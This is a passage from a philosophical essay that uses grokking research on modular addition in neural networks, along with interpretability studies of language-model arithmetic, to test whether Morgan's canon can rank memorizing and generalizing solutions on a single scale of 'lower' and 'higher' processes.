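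*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, while a parallel path finds the last digit, using something like a stored table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

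The model's explanation is more human-like than its calculation. It presumably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and learned separately how to add. Anyone who relied on its description to judge how it adds would make the mistake that the canon is supposed to prevent. If Barrouillet and Thevenot are right, many adults also misdescribe their own arithmetic, because they believe they remember 4 + 3 when they are counting.

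Errors can be just as misleading. When a language model writes out a long sum, one of its digits is sometimes off by one. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats a digit that is one too low as a sign that the model lost a carry, and a digit that is one too high as a sign that it added a carry that wasn't there. A child who forgets to carry also writes a digit that is one too low. *Close enough?* (2026) describes an explanation of such errors in which the model represents the carry as a continuous signal, and noise pushes the signal across the boundary between two digits. If that explanation is right, the model can write the same wrong digit as the child without forgetting a step.

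*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies modular addition in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had studied, using questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could find the answer by moving around it.

Feucht and colleagues established this by moving the model's internal representations between questions. When they inserted the representation of the sum from "6 + 8 =" while the model was answering a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the representation from the question about August into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Even for questions the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October, this method recovered the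 correct sum (here, 30) 63% of the time, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to find the month.

This is close to how a person might add 60 and 70 modulo 113, by adding first and dealing with the modulus afterwards. It is the most human-like method of modular addition that researchers have found in a network, at least in its overall steps. The addition step itself is not human-like, though, because the model uses waves again. *a geometric calculator*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains that the model works out 6 + 8 modulo 2, modulo 5 and modulo 10 in parallel. The model therefore does modular addition using ordinary addition, which it does using several smaller modular additions.

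Some of this may depend on training details that have little to do with people. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that different language models represent numbers with similar waves. But in models trained only on addition, whether waves appear depends on how the input is divided into symbols. When each number is a single symbol, several strategies work, and the representations vary with the training procedure. Similar representations therefore don't guarantee that two models add in the same way, let alone that either adds like a person.

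### People as a yardstick

In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner argues that critics often compare machines with an idealized picture of people. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which combines the assumption that a mental ability must take its human form with an exaggerated view of how well people perform. In animal research, for instance, psychologists have compared children who sat on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced a stranger through Plexiglas, and attributed the difference in results to species.

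Comparisons between people and grokking networks can be unfair in the same way. Nanda and colleagues' main network took about 1,400 passes through its training pairs to memorize them, while Logan's participants needed no more than 72 encounters with each problem. But the participants had known the alphabet since childhood. Buckner also points out that people replay experiences in their sleep and see an object from many angles, so an infant's ten minutes with a new toy might count as tens of thousands of training examples. A fairer test would give people 113 meaningless symbols and part of the table, without telling them that the symbols stood for numbers. They might well memorize the answers they were given and do no better than a network on the rest of the table.

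Buckner is also suspicious of words like "real" and "genuine". If the generalizing solution isn't real addition because the network doesn't understand why its method works, then many adults can't really add either, since they have never thought about why carrying works. If adults recall single-digit sums, they do part of their arithmetic much as the memorizing solution does. The memorizing solution looks more human-like when compared with what people actually do than when compared with an ideal mathematician.

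Millière and Rathkopf (2024) make a related argument in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, using addition as their example. They call the assumption that a model's strategy lacks generality if it differs from the human one "mechanistic chauvinism". In their view, competence depends on how general and flexible the method is, so a model that learned a general algorithm for addition would be competent even if no person adds that way. A model with a giant table of memorized sums would not be, because it couldn't handle new cases.

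They also point to grokking as a case in which performance hides competence, because memorized answers interfere with the adding circuit until cleanup. An observer who saw only the network's wrong answers on held-out pairs would underestimate it. As a guard against anthropomorphism, the canon protects against giving an animal or a machine too much credit, but not against underestimating it.

One reply is that it seems reasonable to judge other systems by how closely they resemble people, because human cognition is the only clear case of thinking and understanding we have. Millière and Rathkopf consider this objection for language models, which also learn from text that people wrote. They accept that research has to start from human abilities, but argue that these should only suggest what to look for. Whether a model has a given ability is an empirical question. If the definition of the ability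 included how human brains carry it out, a computer could never have it, whatever experiments showed.

Millière and Rathkopf's reply is stronger for some abilities than for others. Arithmetic fixes the right answer for every pair of numbers, so we can decide whether a network adds correctly without a human example. We can also decide whether its method is general without one. Understanding is harder to judge without the human case, because people disagree about what it is and mostly explain it by pointing to people who have it. The reply therefore works well for competence at addition, but it doesn't establish that a competent network understands anything.

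The words researchers use can also bias the comparison. Ibrahim and Cheng used a program to look for sentences that describe technology as if it were a person (*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, 2025). Among abstracts of computer science papers that mention language models, the share with at least one such sentence rose from just over 40% in January 2023 to 48% in December 2024. "Memorizing" and "grokking" both name things people do, so they can make either solution sound more human-like than its mechanism is.

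### Which solution is less human-like

The memorizing solution is less human-like in its answers and in how much of the rule it captures, so it is lower on both comparisons, as in the traditional ranking. If adults recall small sums from memory, the generalizing solution is less human-like in its steps, because people don't add by combining waves. If adults count instead, neither solution's steps closely resemble theirs. The direction of learning doesn't make either solution more human-like, since people and networks start with different knowledge.

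One could defend the traditional ranking by taking "human-like" to mean distinctively human. Rote association would then be lower because many animals are capable of it. But the generalizing solution would be higher only if it involved something distinctively human. Adding angles doesn't qualify, since a pair of geared dials can do it. Grasping a rule might, but a circuit that works for only one modulus is weak evidence that the model has grasped a rule.

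Human-likeness therefore applies more naturally to our descriptions of the two mechanisms than to the mechanisms themselves, and it doesn't give us a way to rank them. "It knows the answers by heart" and "it understands addition" both describe a network in human terms, and both go beyond what its weights support. To guard against anthropomorphism, we should ask for evidence before accepting either description, including the one psychologists have traditionally called lower.

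## Lower as earlier to develop or able to do less

Morgan's revised wording ranks processes on a "scale of psychological evolution and development" and doesn't mention people, so a lower process might be one that comes earlier. According to Clatterbuck (2018), in *Dennett's Canon and Major Cognitive Transitions*, Morgan's scale has three levels, with instinct at the bottom, then intelligence, which at the time meant profiting from experience, and then reason. The higher faculties depend on the lower ones for the material they work on, both in the history of a lineage and in the growth of an individual. In a passage that Thomas quotes, Morgan argues that some faculties have not yet "evolved from their lower precursors", so we must not assume that they exist without good reason.

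A network that groks gets the training pairs right before the held-out pairs. If this order decides which solution is lower, it is the memorizing one, as in the traditional ranking.

### Training compared with evolution and childhood

Evolution changes a population over many generations, while training changes a single network, and the next network starts from random weights. Training is more like childhood, in which one individual changes with experience. But children are born with abilities and keep meeting new situations, whereas Nanda and colleagues' main network started with no abilities and went through the same 3,830 pairs about 14,000 times.

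Training does have one advantage over both, because researchers can repeat it under different conditions. When they do, the order can change. Power and colleagues found that accuracy on training and held-out pairs tended to rise together when the training set was larger, and Kumar and colleagues eliminated the delay in a transformer by changing one constant. In ungrokking, networks go from a generalizing solution to a memorizing one. The order therefore depends on training conditions as well as on the two solutions.

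On Morgan's scale, the higher process must also depend on the lower one, but the Fourier circuit doesn't depend on memorized sums. The memorizing solution disappears during cleanup, and the network adds better without it. The circuit does depend on a simpler kind of memory, the stored coordinates of each individual number, which is something like a lower precursor in Morgan's sense.

Even in evolution, earlier development is an unreliable sign of being lower. Steward (2018), in *Morgan's Canon*, suspects that Morgan's hierarchy seemed more obvious than it was because of two false assumptions. One is that evolution, in Sober's phrase, "always marches from simple to complex". The other is left over from the idea that every species has a place on a single line from lowest to highest.

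### Waves in networks that still memorize

Whether memorizing comes first also depends on which stage of each solution's development we compare. Swaroop looked for signs of the generalizing solution in the weights of networks that had almost finished memorizing their training pairs.

These networks had 256 neurons and added modulo 97. Each neuron has 97 weights for the first number, 97 for the second and 97 for the possible answers. In finished networks, Swaroop found that most neurons' incoming weights form square waves, which switch between a high value and a low one with little in between. In about 96% of neurons, the strongest waves in the three sets have the same frequency. In the neurons with clear waves, the phase of the outgoing wave is almost exactly the sum of the two incoming phases. The same rule holds in a network that applies the same weights to both numbers, where He and colleagues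 found that the outgoing phase was double the incoming one.

Swaroop took networks that had only just memorized their training pairs, kept only the frequency and three phases of each neuron's strongest waves, and built new networks with perfect waves of equal size in their place. For networks trained on correct answers, this raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 0% to 85.2%, averaged over 15 runs. The same procedure gives about 1% on random weights, so the procedure alone can't supply the ability to add. Much of the pattern needed for addition was already in the weights while the networks were still answering held-out pairs wrongly.

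Swaroop also trained other networks with 30% of the answers replaced by false ones. At the end of training, they got only 0.40% of held-out pairs right, but networks rebuilt from their waves got 95.8% right. Since the original networks never grokked, this result is weak evidence about what happens before grokking, but it suggests that a network can contain the wave structure throughout training without its answers ever reflecting it.

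The rebuilding accounts for part of these results. Swaroop also built networks from scratch, choosing each neuron's incoming phases at random and setting its outgoing phase to their sum. With 256 neurons, these networks got 98.5% of pairs right. Almost any set of phases that obeys the rule will therefore add well when rebuilt as clean waves of equal size. The memorizing networks had roughly the right phases but lacked the clean waves. When Swaroop kept the sizes and constants they had learned, accuracy at this early stage was only 37% to 63%.

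The test can also miss a working solution, so a low score is poor evidence that a network lacks structure. Swaroop trained three networks that used tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of ReLU. They got 99.6% of held-out pairs right, but the rebuilt versions got 0.8%, apparently because the original networks' phases follow a slightly different rule.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm the network already had. "Algorithm" seems too strong a word for a set of phases that can't yet produce right answers in the network that contains them. A safer claim is that the network already had many of the algorithm's parts.

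### Useful features before correct answers

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, looked for early signs of generalization without building waves into the test. They trained networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 31. Their update rule takes steps of a fixed length however small the gradient is, so the weights can keep moving when the loss hardly changes. Before starting 20 runs, they chose to examine updates 4,500 to 12,000.

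In every run, the network got all its training pairs right throughout this period, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90%, though someone watching only the training loss would have thought that learning had stalled.

At various points in training, the researchers fitted a separate output layer to the outputs of the network's neurons, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on held-out pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network did. The neurons' outputs already contained enough information to do the addition, but the network's own output layer did not yet use it well. This is better evidence than Swaroop's that the network itself had useful features, because the researchers did not have to replace its neurons with idealized ones.

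A neuron that responds only to the sum has the same output for (10, 20) and (11, 19), because both pairs add up to 30. The share of the neurons' activity that depends only on the sum rose from about 2% to 12% during the chosen period. Even an ideal network of squaring neurons reaches only 40%, because squaring also produces signals that depend on the difference between the numbers or on just one of them.

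Swaroop's networks had much of the structure as soon as they had memorized the training pairs, while these networks developed a good deal of it later. The two studies trained networks differently and measured different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. A wave can have the right phase while still being too weak to make up much of a neuron's activity.

If "earlier" means first to determine the network's answers, the memorizing solution is lower, because Nanda and colleagues' network fitted its training pairs before it relied on its key frequencies. If "earlier" means first to appear in the weights, neither solution is clearly lower. In Swaroop's earliest measurement, taken when memorization is nearly complete, the network already contains parts of both solutions. Neither study shows that the generalizing solution's waves came before the memorized answers.

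It may not make sense to give the two solutions separate starting times. Random weights already contain a little of every wave, so we would have to decide how strong a wave must be before it counts.

Comparative psychologists mostly date faculties by behavior, which shows when a process starts to control what an animal or child does, but the process may have developed well before that. Clatterbuck raises a related problem for Morgan's levels. She argues that if animals moved gradually from intelligence to reason, the break between these kinds of mind no longer seems so sharp. Grokking is a reason to be careful with this inference, because the network's weights change gradually even though it goes from answers tied to particular pairs to a method that works for all of them.

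### Losing the ability to add

Some networks stop generalizing if training continues long enough. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained one network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and another on modular addition, both for much longer than usual. Each network first fitted its training examples, then generalized, and eventually lost much of its accuracy on new examples while remaining perfectly accurate on the training examples. Prakash and Martin call this last phase anti-grokking.

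The image network still got about half the test images right, when guessing would get a tenth, so the researchers go too far in describing its collapse as a return to chance. Trained without weight decay, this network generalized best after about a million steps and declined between then and step ten million. With some weight decay, the drop was very slight.

Anti-grokking, unlike ungrokking, happens without removing any training examples. Varma and colleagues' efficiency account doesn't predict it, at least in the image network, because that account relies on weight decay to favor one circuit over another.

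Prakash and Martin argue that the final state is also different from early memorization. Their main test shuffles all the numbers in a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement. If the shuffled matrix still amplifies some inputs far more than a random one would, the weights themselves must have unusual values. They call these anomalies correlation traps. Without weight decay, the image network had no traps after 100,000 steps or after a million, but after ten million it had an average of 7.5 in its first layer and one in its second.

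In the image network, the strongest pattern in the first layer changed from noise to a smooth ring, and finally to a shape like an 8. The researchers think this shows that the network had stored typical training images. They attribute the collapse in the addition network to forgetting instead. That network must still have fitted the training pairs, but the traps don't show how.

Whatever its mechanism, the late state counts as a memorizing solution. If later solutions are higher, a network that has lost the ability to add would rank above one that can still add. Ranking each solution by its first appearance doesn't avoid this if Prakash and Martin are right that the late state is new, because it would then first appear after generalization. Order of appearance gives the traditional ranking only if we ignore what happens after the network has grokked.

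### What each solution can do

Another reading, associated with Sober, ranks processes by what they can do. A higher process can do everything that a lower one can, and more. This fits Morgan's idea that evolution adds new faculties to old ones, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, attribute to him the slightly different assumption that an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one. An animal with both reason and trial-and-error learning can do whatever trial and error makes possible, even if reason alone does not make it possible.

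Morgan also believed that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. Together, the two assumptions give the canon some support. If a lower faculty already produces a behavior, a higher one would bring no new advantage by producing it too, so the behavior alone doesn't give us reason to think that the higher faculty evolved. Philosophers have generally thought that Morgan's own argument for the canon is fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober disagree, although their main aim is to explain where the argument fits in his thinking, not to defend it.

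Applying the same reasoning to training could be misleading. A memorizing solution already gives the right answer for every training pair, and the training loss doesn't include held-out pairs, so the ability to answer new pairs gives the generalizing solution no advantage during training. If Varma and colleagues are right, weight decay favors it instead because its weights are smaller, and the ability that makes it seem higher is a by-product. Morgan's second assumption can still hold in such a case, but only if "advantage" includes doing an old task more efficiently.

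We can also apply the capacity reading directly to the two trained solutions. With p = 113, the generalizing solution is right on all 12,769 pairs, including the 3,830 training pairs that the memorizing solution gets right. It can do more than the memorizing solution, so it is higher.

This depends on the training answers being correct. When some are wrong, as in the experiment by Doshi and colleagues, the Fourier algorithm gives the correct sums instead. If the task is to reproduce the training answers, each solution can do something the other can't, so neither is lower in this sense.

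The ranking reverses if we compare types of mechanism. With enough neurons, the hand-built design can store the complete addition table, the same table with one answer changed, or a table filled in at random.

The Fourier algorithm is far more limited, even if we let it vary. Suppose we can put each first number at any of the 113 positions on the circle, do the same for each second number, and attach any answer to each position of the summed angle. That makes 3 × 113 = 339 choices with 113 options each, so the algorithm can produce at most 113³³⁹ different tables, including the one for subtraction. There are 113³⁸³⁰ ways to assign answers to the training pairs, so the algorithm can fit only a tiny fraction of them and almost certainly can't fit random labels.

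The Fourier algorithm can't store exceptions because it uses the same frequency for both numbers and keeps only the angle of their sum. This restriction also lets it answer new pairs correctly. Waves in general don't have this limit, since any table of answers can be written as a combination of waves if every frequency for the first number can be paired with every frequency for the second.

As a type of mechanism, memorizing can therefore produce every table that the Fourier algorithm can, and vastly more, so it is the higher explanation if "lower" means able to do less. This flexibility requires it to have an answer for every pair. Because it could fit any set of training answers equally well, we can't infer its answers on other pairs from its fit to the true ones.

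Steward's own interpretation of "lower" divides in a similar way. She suggests that lower processes imply fewer further abilities, adapt less well to unexpected events, and apply to a narrower range of problems. Her example is a spider's web, which is astonishing but built by running a specialized program. If the web fails, the spider is unlikely to think of another way to get a meal.

The memorizing solution is lower if we judge by how many further abilities each solution implies. If we know only that a network has stored the answers to certain pairs, we can't expect it to get others right, but a network with the Fourier circuit should get them all right. However, the Fourier circuit is lower in the range of problems it can solve, because it is specialized for one kind of problem, while memorizing works for any table. Adaptability depends on what changes, since the Fourier circuit can handle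 a new pair, but a hand-built table can accommodate one changed answer by moving a single weight.

### A table with every answer

If a memorizing solution seems unintelligent only because it fails on new pairs, a complete table should seem as intelligent as the Fourier circuit. The philosopher Ned Block described a much larger table of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his thought experiment, programmers list every sensible typed conversation that fits within a fixed length of time. Each time someone types a sentence, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types its next line.

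This machine could talk as sensibly as a person for the allotted time, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence, because the programmers did the thinking when they decided which conversations were sensible. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on how a system produces it, not just on what the system does or could do.

One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine, because there are far too many possible conversations, so our intuitions about it may be worthless. Block thought it was enough for the machine to be possible in principle. A table for modular addition could actually be built, since its 12,769 answers would fit in a small booklet. But intuitions about intelligence are less helpful here, because few people would call either the booklet or the Fourier circuit intelligent.

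The comparison still helps to identify what the table lacks, even though it has every right answer. Block's point about the programmers suggests that the table lacks answers of its own, because someone else had to work out every sum. A trained Fourier circuit gives right answers to 8,939 pairs whose sums never appeared in its training. But a programmer who knew trigonometry could also build the circuit by hand, and then its method would come from someone else too. The handmade circuit would still differ from the table in how its answers are related. Moving the stored position of 60 would change the circuit's answer to every sum with 60 as an input, whereas changing one entry in the table leaves the others unchanged.

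Connections of this kind are central to the account of understanding in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), which distinguishes three levels. A model has conceptual understanding when it represents different appearances of the same thing with a common feature. It understands the state of the world when it links such features into facts and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on memorized facts and uses a compact circuit that connects them. The paper's example of this shift is grokking in modular addition.

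On this account, the memorizing solution is lower even if its table is complete, because its answers remain separate facts. This supports the traditional ranking, whichever solution came first and however many answers each gets right. But the account also has to cover networks that use both solutions at once, such as those of Doshi and colleagues, which could add while also retaining the false answers they had memorized. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that models often run several mechanisms in parallel, and consider this one reason a model's understanding differs greatly from a person's. One circuit in a network may therefore have principled understanding even if the network as a whole doesn't rely on that circuit alone for its answers.

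## Whether the disagreement defeats a single scale

The table shows how each proposed meaning of "lower" ranks the two solutions when p = 113 and the network trains on about 3,830 pairs, as in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment.

| "Lower" means | Lower solution | What changes the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Needs smaller weights | Generalizing | A training set below the critical size, which is probably between 800 and 2,000 pairs |
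| Takes fewer bits to describe | Generalizing | Very few answers to store (the threshold varies from about ten to over a thousand with the language) |
| Stores fewer items | Generalizing | Fewer than 113 training pairs |
| Has fewer kinds of representation | Memorizing | Nothing known; more training pairs make no difference |
| Has fewer inner variables | Memorizing | Treating the two numbers as separate stimuli |
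| Takes less time to answer | Memorizing | Running both solutions in networks of the same size, which produces a tie |
| Gives less human-like answers | Memorizing | Comparing steps instead of answers, if adults recall small sums |
| Comes earlier | Memorizing | Ungrokking, or dating the solutions by their weights, which gives no clear order |
| Can do less | Memorizing | Comparing types of mechanism instead of trained solutions |

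The memorizing solution is lower in six rows and the generalizing solution in three, but this score means little because it depends on how we divide the rows. The Fourier circuit uses fewer frequencies and fewer output directions than the hand-built table. If each of those counts had its own row, the score would be six to five.

### Disagreement between measures and within them

Two people who both take "lower" to mean "having fewer representations" can still rank the solutions differently if one counts stored items and the other counts kinds. They can settle this by agreeing on what to count. Several entries in the last column of the table are ambiguities like this. According to *In defense of epicycles* (2023), measuring how complex something is for people to learn raises a similar problem, because formal complexity depends on which representations and operations we assume the learner already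 has. Description length has the same weakness, since modular addition takes 72 bits in a language with a remainder operation and thousands of bits in one that has to list the coordinates of every number.

The measures conflict even when everyone agrees on definitions. Suppose everyone compares weights by the ordinary norm at equal logits and uses the same rule for counting kinds of representation. The generalizing solution is still lower than the memorizing one by weights and higher by kinds. Neither result is a mistake, because a circuit can need only small weights and still contain several kinds of representation.

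Efficiency can give a definite ranking of the two solutions for each size of training set, even though the ranking changes with the number of training pairs. Similarly, flying is faster than taking the train for long trips and slower for short ones, but the meaning of "faster" is still clear. Efficiency doesn't, however, provide the kind of fixed scale Morgan had in mind.

Comparative psychologists had found conflicts between measures before anyone studied grokking. Cecilia Heyes, in *Simple minds* (2012), drawing on Fitzpatrick, lists several ways an explanation can be simple. It may be easy to understand, or involve few causes, few repetitions of a process, few evolutionary changes or little memory. It may also explain similar behavior in different species by the same process. An associative explanation might involve few causes and evolutionary changes but many repetitions and a lot of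 memory. The hand-built table similarly uses a single kind of association but repeats it 3,830 times.

### The argument against a single scale

These conflicts suggest an argument against the canon as a general rule:

1. The canon needs an ordering of processes from lower to higher.
2. The meanings in the table are the serious candidates for that ordering.
3. They conflict in a case where researchers know the mechanisms.
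4. Nothing privileges one of them over the others.
5. Therefore, the canon gives no general verdict on which explanation to prefer.

Some versions of the canon don't require a full ordering. Besides the strong and weak versions, Fitzpatrick describes a prohibitive one, common among behaviorists, that bans all explanations in terms of mental states. It requires only a line between cognitive and non-cognitive processes, so it can't rank two solutions on the same side of that line. He also describes a cautionary version, used to remind students of past mistakes such as Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to people's unintended cues. This version requires no detailed scale, but it gives no specific guidance on which explanation to accept.

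Curry argues in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* that Morgan has often been misread and wanted researchers only to refrain from accepting default interpretations. But even Curry describes the canon as favoring the least mentalistic fair interpretation, and "least" implies a comparison. Any version of the canon that helps a researcher choose between two explanations seems to need some ordering.

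The list of candidates may be incomplete. Mercado notes that the psychologist Sara Shettleworth treats processes found in many species as lower. For networks, the nearest equivalent would be how many have each solution. Adding this measure wouldn't remove the conflict, however, because the argument requires only two serious candidates that rank the solutions differently.

A defender of Morgan's canon would do better to drop every row about size, number or speed. Morgan denied that simplicity is a necessary criterion of truth, and Thomas considers it a misinterpretation to read the canon as a principle of parsimony. The remaining rows are human-likeness, order of appearance and ability, and the memorizing solution is lower in all three, as in the traditional ranking.

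This is the best case for a single scale, but it depends on a particular choice in each row. We have to compare the solutions' answers instead of their steps, date each solution by when it determines those answers, and compare what trained solutions can do instead of what each type of mechanism could do. A defender needs a reason for each choice besides the traditional ranking it gives. Still, the argument is weaker against someone who rejects parsimony than against the many psychologists who read the canon as a parsimony rule.

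Nobody has fully described how a trained network memorizes, so the claim that researchers know the mechanisms also needs qualifying. The counts of items, kinds and inner variables all use the hand-built table in place of a trained network. But the conflict remains without those counts. The generalizing solution is lower by the measured weights of trained networks, while the memorizing solution is lower by order and by ability, based on measurements of when networks get training and held-out pairs right.

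### More than one explanation of a circuit

Even a complete record of a network's activity may not determine which explanation we should rank. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity at each layer. The expression `(a+b)%113` is behaviorally faithful to a network that adds with waves, but not explanatorily faithful, because the network never divides by 113.

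This distinction excludes many explanations that fit only the network's answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation of its behavior on a given set of inputs. If they are right, there is one explanation to rank, even if researchers haven't found it.

In practice, researchers have only approximations to this ideal, and several may fit about equally well. For example, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used midpoints to describe a network that Zhong and colleagues had called a Clock. Even a unique explanation might not have a unique number of parts, since we can describe the same Fourier circuit as hundreds of neurons or as ten directions.

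The ranking also depends on the level of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use three levels proposed by the neuroscientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. At the lowest level, both solutions consist of matrix multiplications and simple functions run on the same chips, so there is little basis for ranking them if their networks have the same design. Memorizing pairs and adding angles differ at the level of algorithms, which is also where Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness.

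One could reasonably settle on that level, since the canon is about processes, not hardware. This would exclude some descriptions, but weights, description length and kinds of representation would still rank the two solutions differently.

### Reasons to privilege one measure

Even if all the measures agreed, we would still need a reason to think the lower process is more likely to be the right one. This is the philosopher Tobias Starzak's main argument against the canon. As Mercado summarizes it, whichever psychological scale we choose, we can't justify assuming that explanations at one position on it are better than those at another. Mercado compares this to ranking people by beauty. However we define beauty, the ranking gives us no reason to think that everyone at the ugly end is inherently better.

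The conflict in the table makes it hard to say which solution is lower, but Starzak's argument doesn't depend on grokking and would apply even if the answer were obvious. A defender of the canon therefore has to find a clear measure that is also connected to what is likely to be true.

Evolution gives us reasons to expect particular abilities in particular species, but not to prefer the lower explanation in every case. Heyes considers the arguments that reasoning requires a larger brain, which uses more energy, so fewer species are likely to have it, and that a species is unlikely to have an ability its close relatives lack. Following Fitzpatrick, she points out that both arguments can favor the higher explanation when a species has a large brain, lives where reasoning would be especially useful, or is closely related to humans.

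Weight decay has a similar effect on networks, since the solution it favors depends on the number of training pairs. Even if we know that mechanisms require resources, we can't tell which one to expect unless we also know the circumstances.

### Morgan's own justification

Philosophers disagree about whether Morgan's own reason for expecting lower faculties works. Morgan held that when species diverge, any faculty may increase or decrease relative to the others. He took this to mean that a species could have a lower faculty without a higher one but not the reverse. If that were true, lower faculties would be more common, which would be some reason to expect them. But Heyes reports Sober's objection that if any faculty can vary freely, a species could also lose a lower faculty and keep a higher one. Sober concluded that Morgan's principle was too permissive to justify the canon.

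Clatterbuck and Sober base their defense of Morgan's argument on his two assumptions that a higher faculty always comes with a lower one and that a new faculty must bring a new advantage. An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions could support the canon:

1. Suppose that 60 species can learn by trial and error. Any species that can reason must be among them, and 10 of them can.
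2. We see an animal from one of these species open a gate, which trial and error is enough to explain.
3. Reason must have given the 10 species some further advantage, but opening the gate is not an example of it, since they could already do that without reason.
4. If all 60 species are equally likely to open gates, seeing one do so leaves the probability that it can reason at 10 in 60, or about 17%.
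5. To raise that probability, we would need to see the animal do something that trial and error can't explain.

On these assumptions, it would be a mistake to infer from the opened gate that the animal can reason. But the example doesn't show that an animal with both faculties used the lower one this time. It also depends on the made-up proportion in the first step. If 50 of the 60 species could reason, this animal probably could too, although the opened gate still wouldn't be evidence of it.

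The two solutions don't fit the first assumption, because the memorizing solution disappears during cleanup. Morgan's argument therefore can't justify favoring the traditional ranking here. It might still do so for animals, if their faculties are nested as he supposed.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposes a rule similar to the canon, that we should not credit animals with comprehension when competence alone would explain what they do. Clatterbuck argues that principles like this depend on strong assumptions about what kinds of minds there are and how they evolve. If she is right, the canon could be a good rule for some groups of animals but not others, and we would have to know a good deal about their minds to tell which.

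### What training is likely to produce

For networks, the best candidate for a privileged measure is one that predicts which solution training will produce. If a researcher knew that most networks trained in a certain way end up with small weights, they could reasonably expect the solution that needs smaller weights. This would connect the ranking to the truth, a connection that Starzak says no psychological scale has.

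No single measure predicts throughout training which solution will determine a network's answers. Early on, it tends to be the solution the network learns faster. Later, with enough weight decay and training data, it tends to be the more efficient one. In the main network of Nanda and colleagues, the best guess would be the memorizing solution at epoch 1,400 and the generalizing solution at epoch 14,000. The best guess also depends on the task, since some networks that Power and colleagues trained on harder operations did not generalize in the time allowed.

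A researcher who knows all this can estimate the probability of each solution directly. Suppose 90 out of 100 networks trained the same way for the same time have memorized their training pairs, and the other 10 have learned to add. A new network gets all its training pairs right. A network with either solution would do this, so the probability that the new one can add is still 10%.

Now the researcher tests one held-out pair, and the network gets it right. A memorizing network that guessed would be right about once in 113 tries, so the probability that this network can add rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 113), or about 93%. After a second correct answer, the probability is above 99.9%. The researcher should choose pairs whose reverse was not in the training set, because some memorizing networks get reversed pairs right.

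The calculation doesn't use the terms "lower" and "higher", and placing the memorizing solution lower on some scale would add nothing to the 90%. When we don't have such frequencies, a measure that predicts the results of training is useful, but only because it predicts them, so we should stop using it wherever it predicts badly.

### Ranking only where every measure agrees

We could avoid choosing a measure by calling one mechanism lower than another only when no measure ranks it higher. This gives a partial ordering, in which some pairs of mechanisms have no order. Box sizes work this way if we compare height, width and depth separately. A shoebox is smaller than a refrigerator, but a long, flat box is neither smaller nor larger than a tall, narrow one.

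A partial ordering can rank some mechanisms. For example, it ranks a hand-built table that stores 1,000 pairs lower than one that stores the same pairs and 3,000 more. The smaller table has a norm of about 63 instead of 126, and its list of answers takes about 6,800 bits instead of 27,300. It also stores fewer items and gives fewer right answers. Both tables have one kind of representation, and a computer can look up an answer equally fast in either, so no measure ranks the larger table lower.

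The ordering works here because one mechanism contains the other, which isn't true of the memorizing and generalizing solutions. With 3,830 training pairs, the generalizing solution is lower by weights, bits and stored items, while the memorizing solution is lower in the other six rows. Neither is therefore lower in the partial ordering, so the canon can't be used to choose between them.

With very few training pairs, the traditional ranking holds on every measure, at least if we keep the version of each measure in the table and don't compare steps or types of mechanism. For eight pairs, the answers take about 55 bits to list, compared with 72 for the Python expression. Memorizing requires eight stored items instead of 113, and presumably smaller weights, so the memorizing solution is lower in all nine rows. As the training set grows, the ranking no longer holds on all of them well before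 the set reaches the sizes used in grokking experiments.

Combining the measures into one score would always produce a ranking, but we would have to decide how many bits count as much as one kind of representation, or how much extra weight norm counts as much as an earlier appearance. Modular addition doesn't determine these conversion rates, so we could choose them to produce either the traditional ranking or the opposite one.

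### Objections to using networks

A psychologist might object that small networks have no psychology, so conflicts between measures of their complexity don't affect a rule about minds. This is a good objection to applying Morgan's own scale to small networks. Animals' faculties might be nested even though the networks' two solutions aren't.

This defense is weaker for measures that don't refer to minds, such as description length. Anyone who says these measures agree when applied to minds should explain why, especially since measures also conflict in animals. As Halina noted of chimpanzees, the explanation with the fewest evolutionary changes may involve more cognitive processes.

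Morgan's canon ranks an interpretation by the faculty or process it refers to, so ranking processes is part of applying it. The measures are therefore relevant to the canon even though they rank mechanisms rather than explanations. Ranking explanations by their own simplicity would apply the standard that Morgan rejected.

An explanation's length is also a poor guide to its quality. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation uses regularities in the data to describe the data more briefly. They add that a compressed file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original. An explanation has to be short in a way that helps someone understand, and what helps depends partly on the person.

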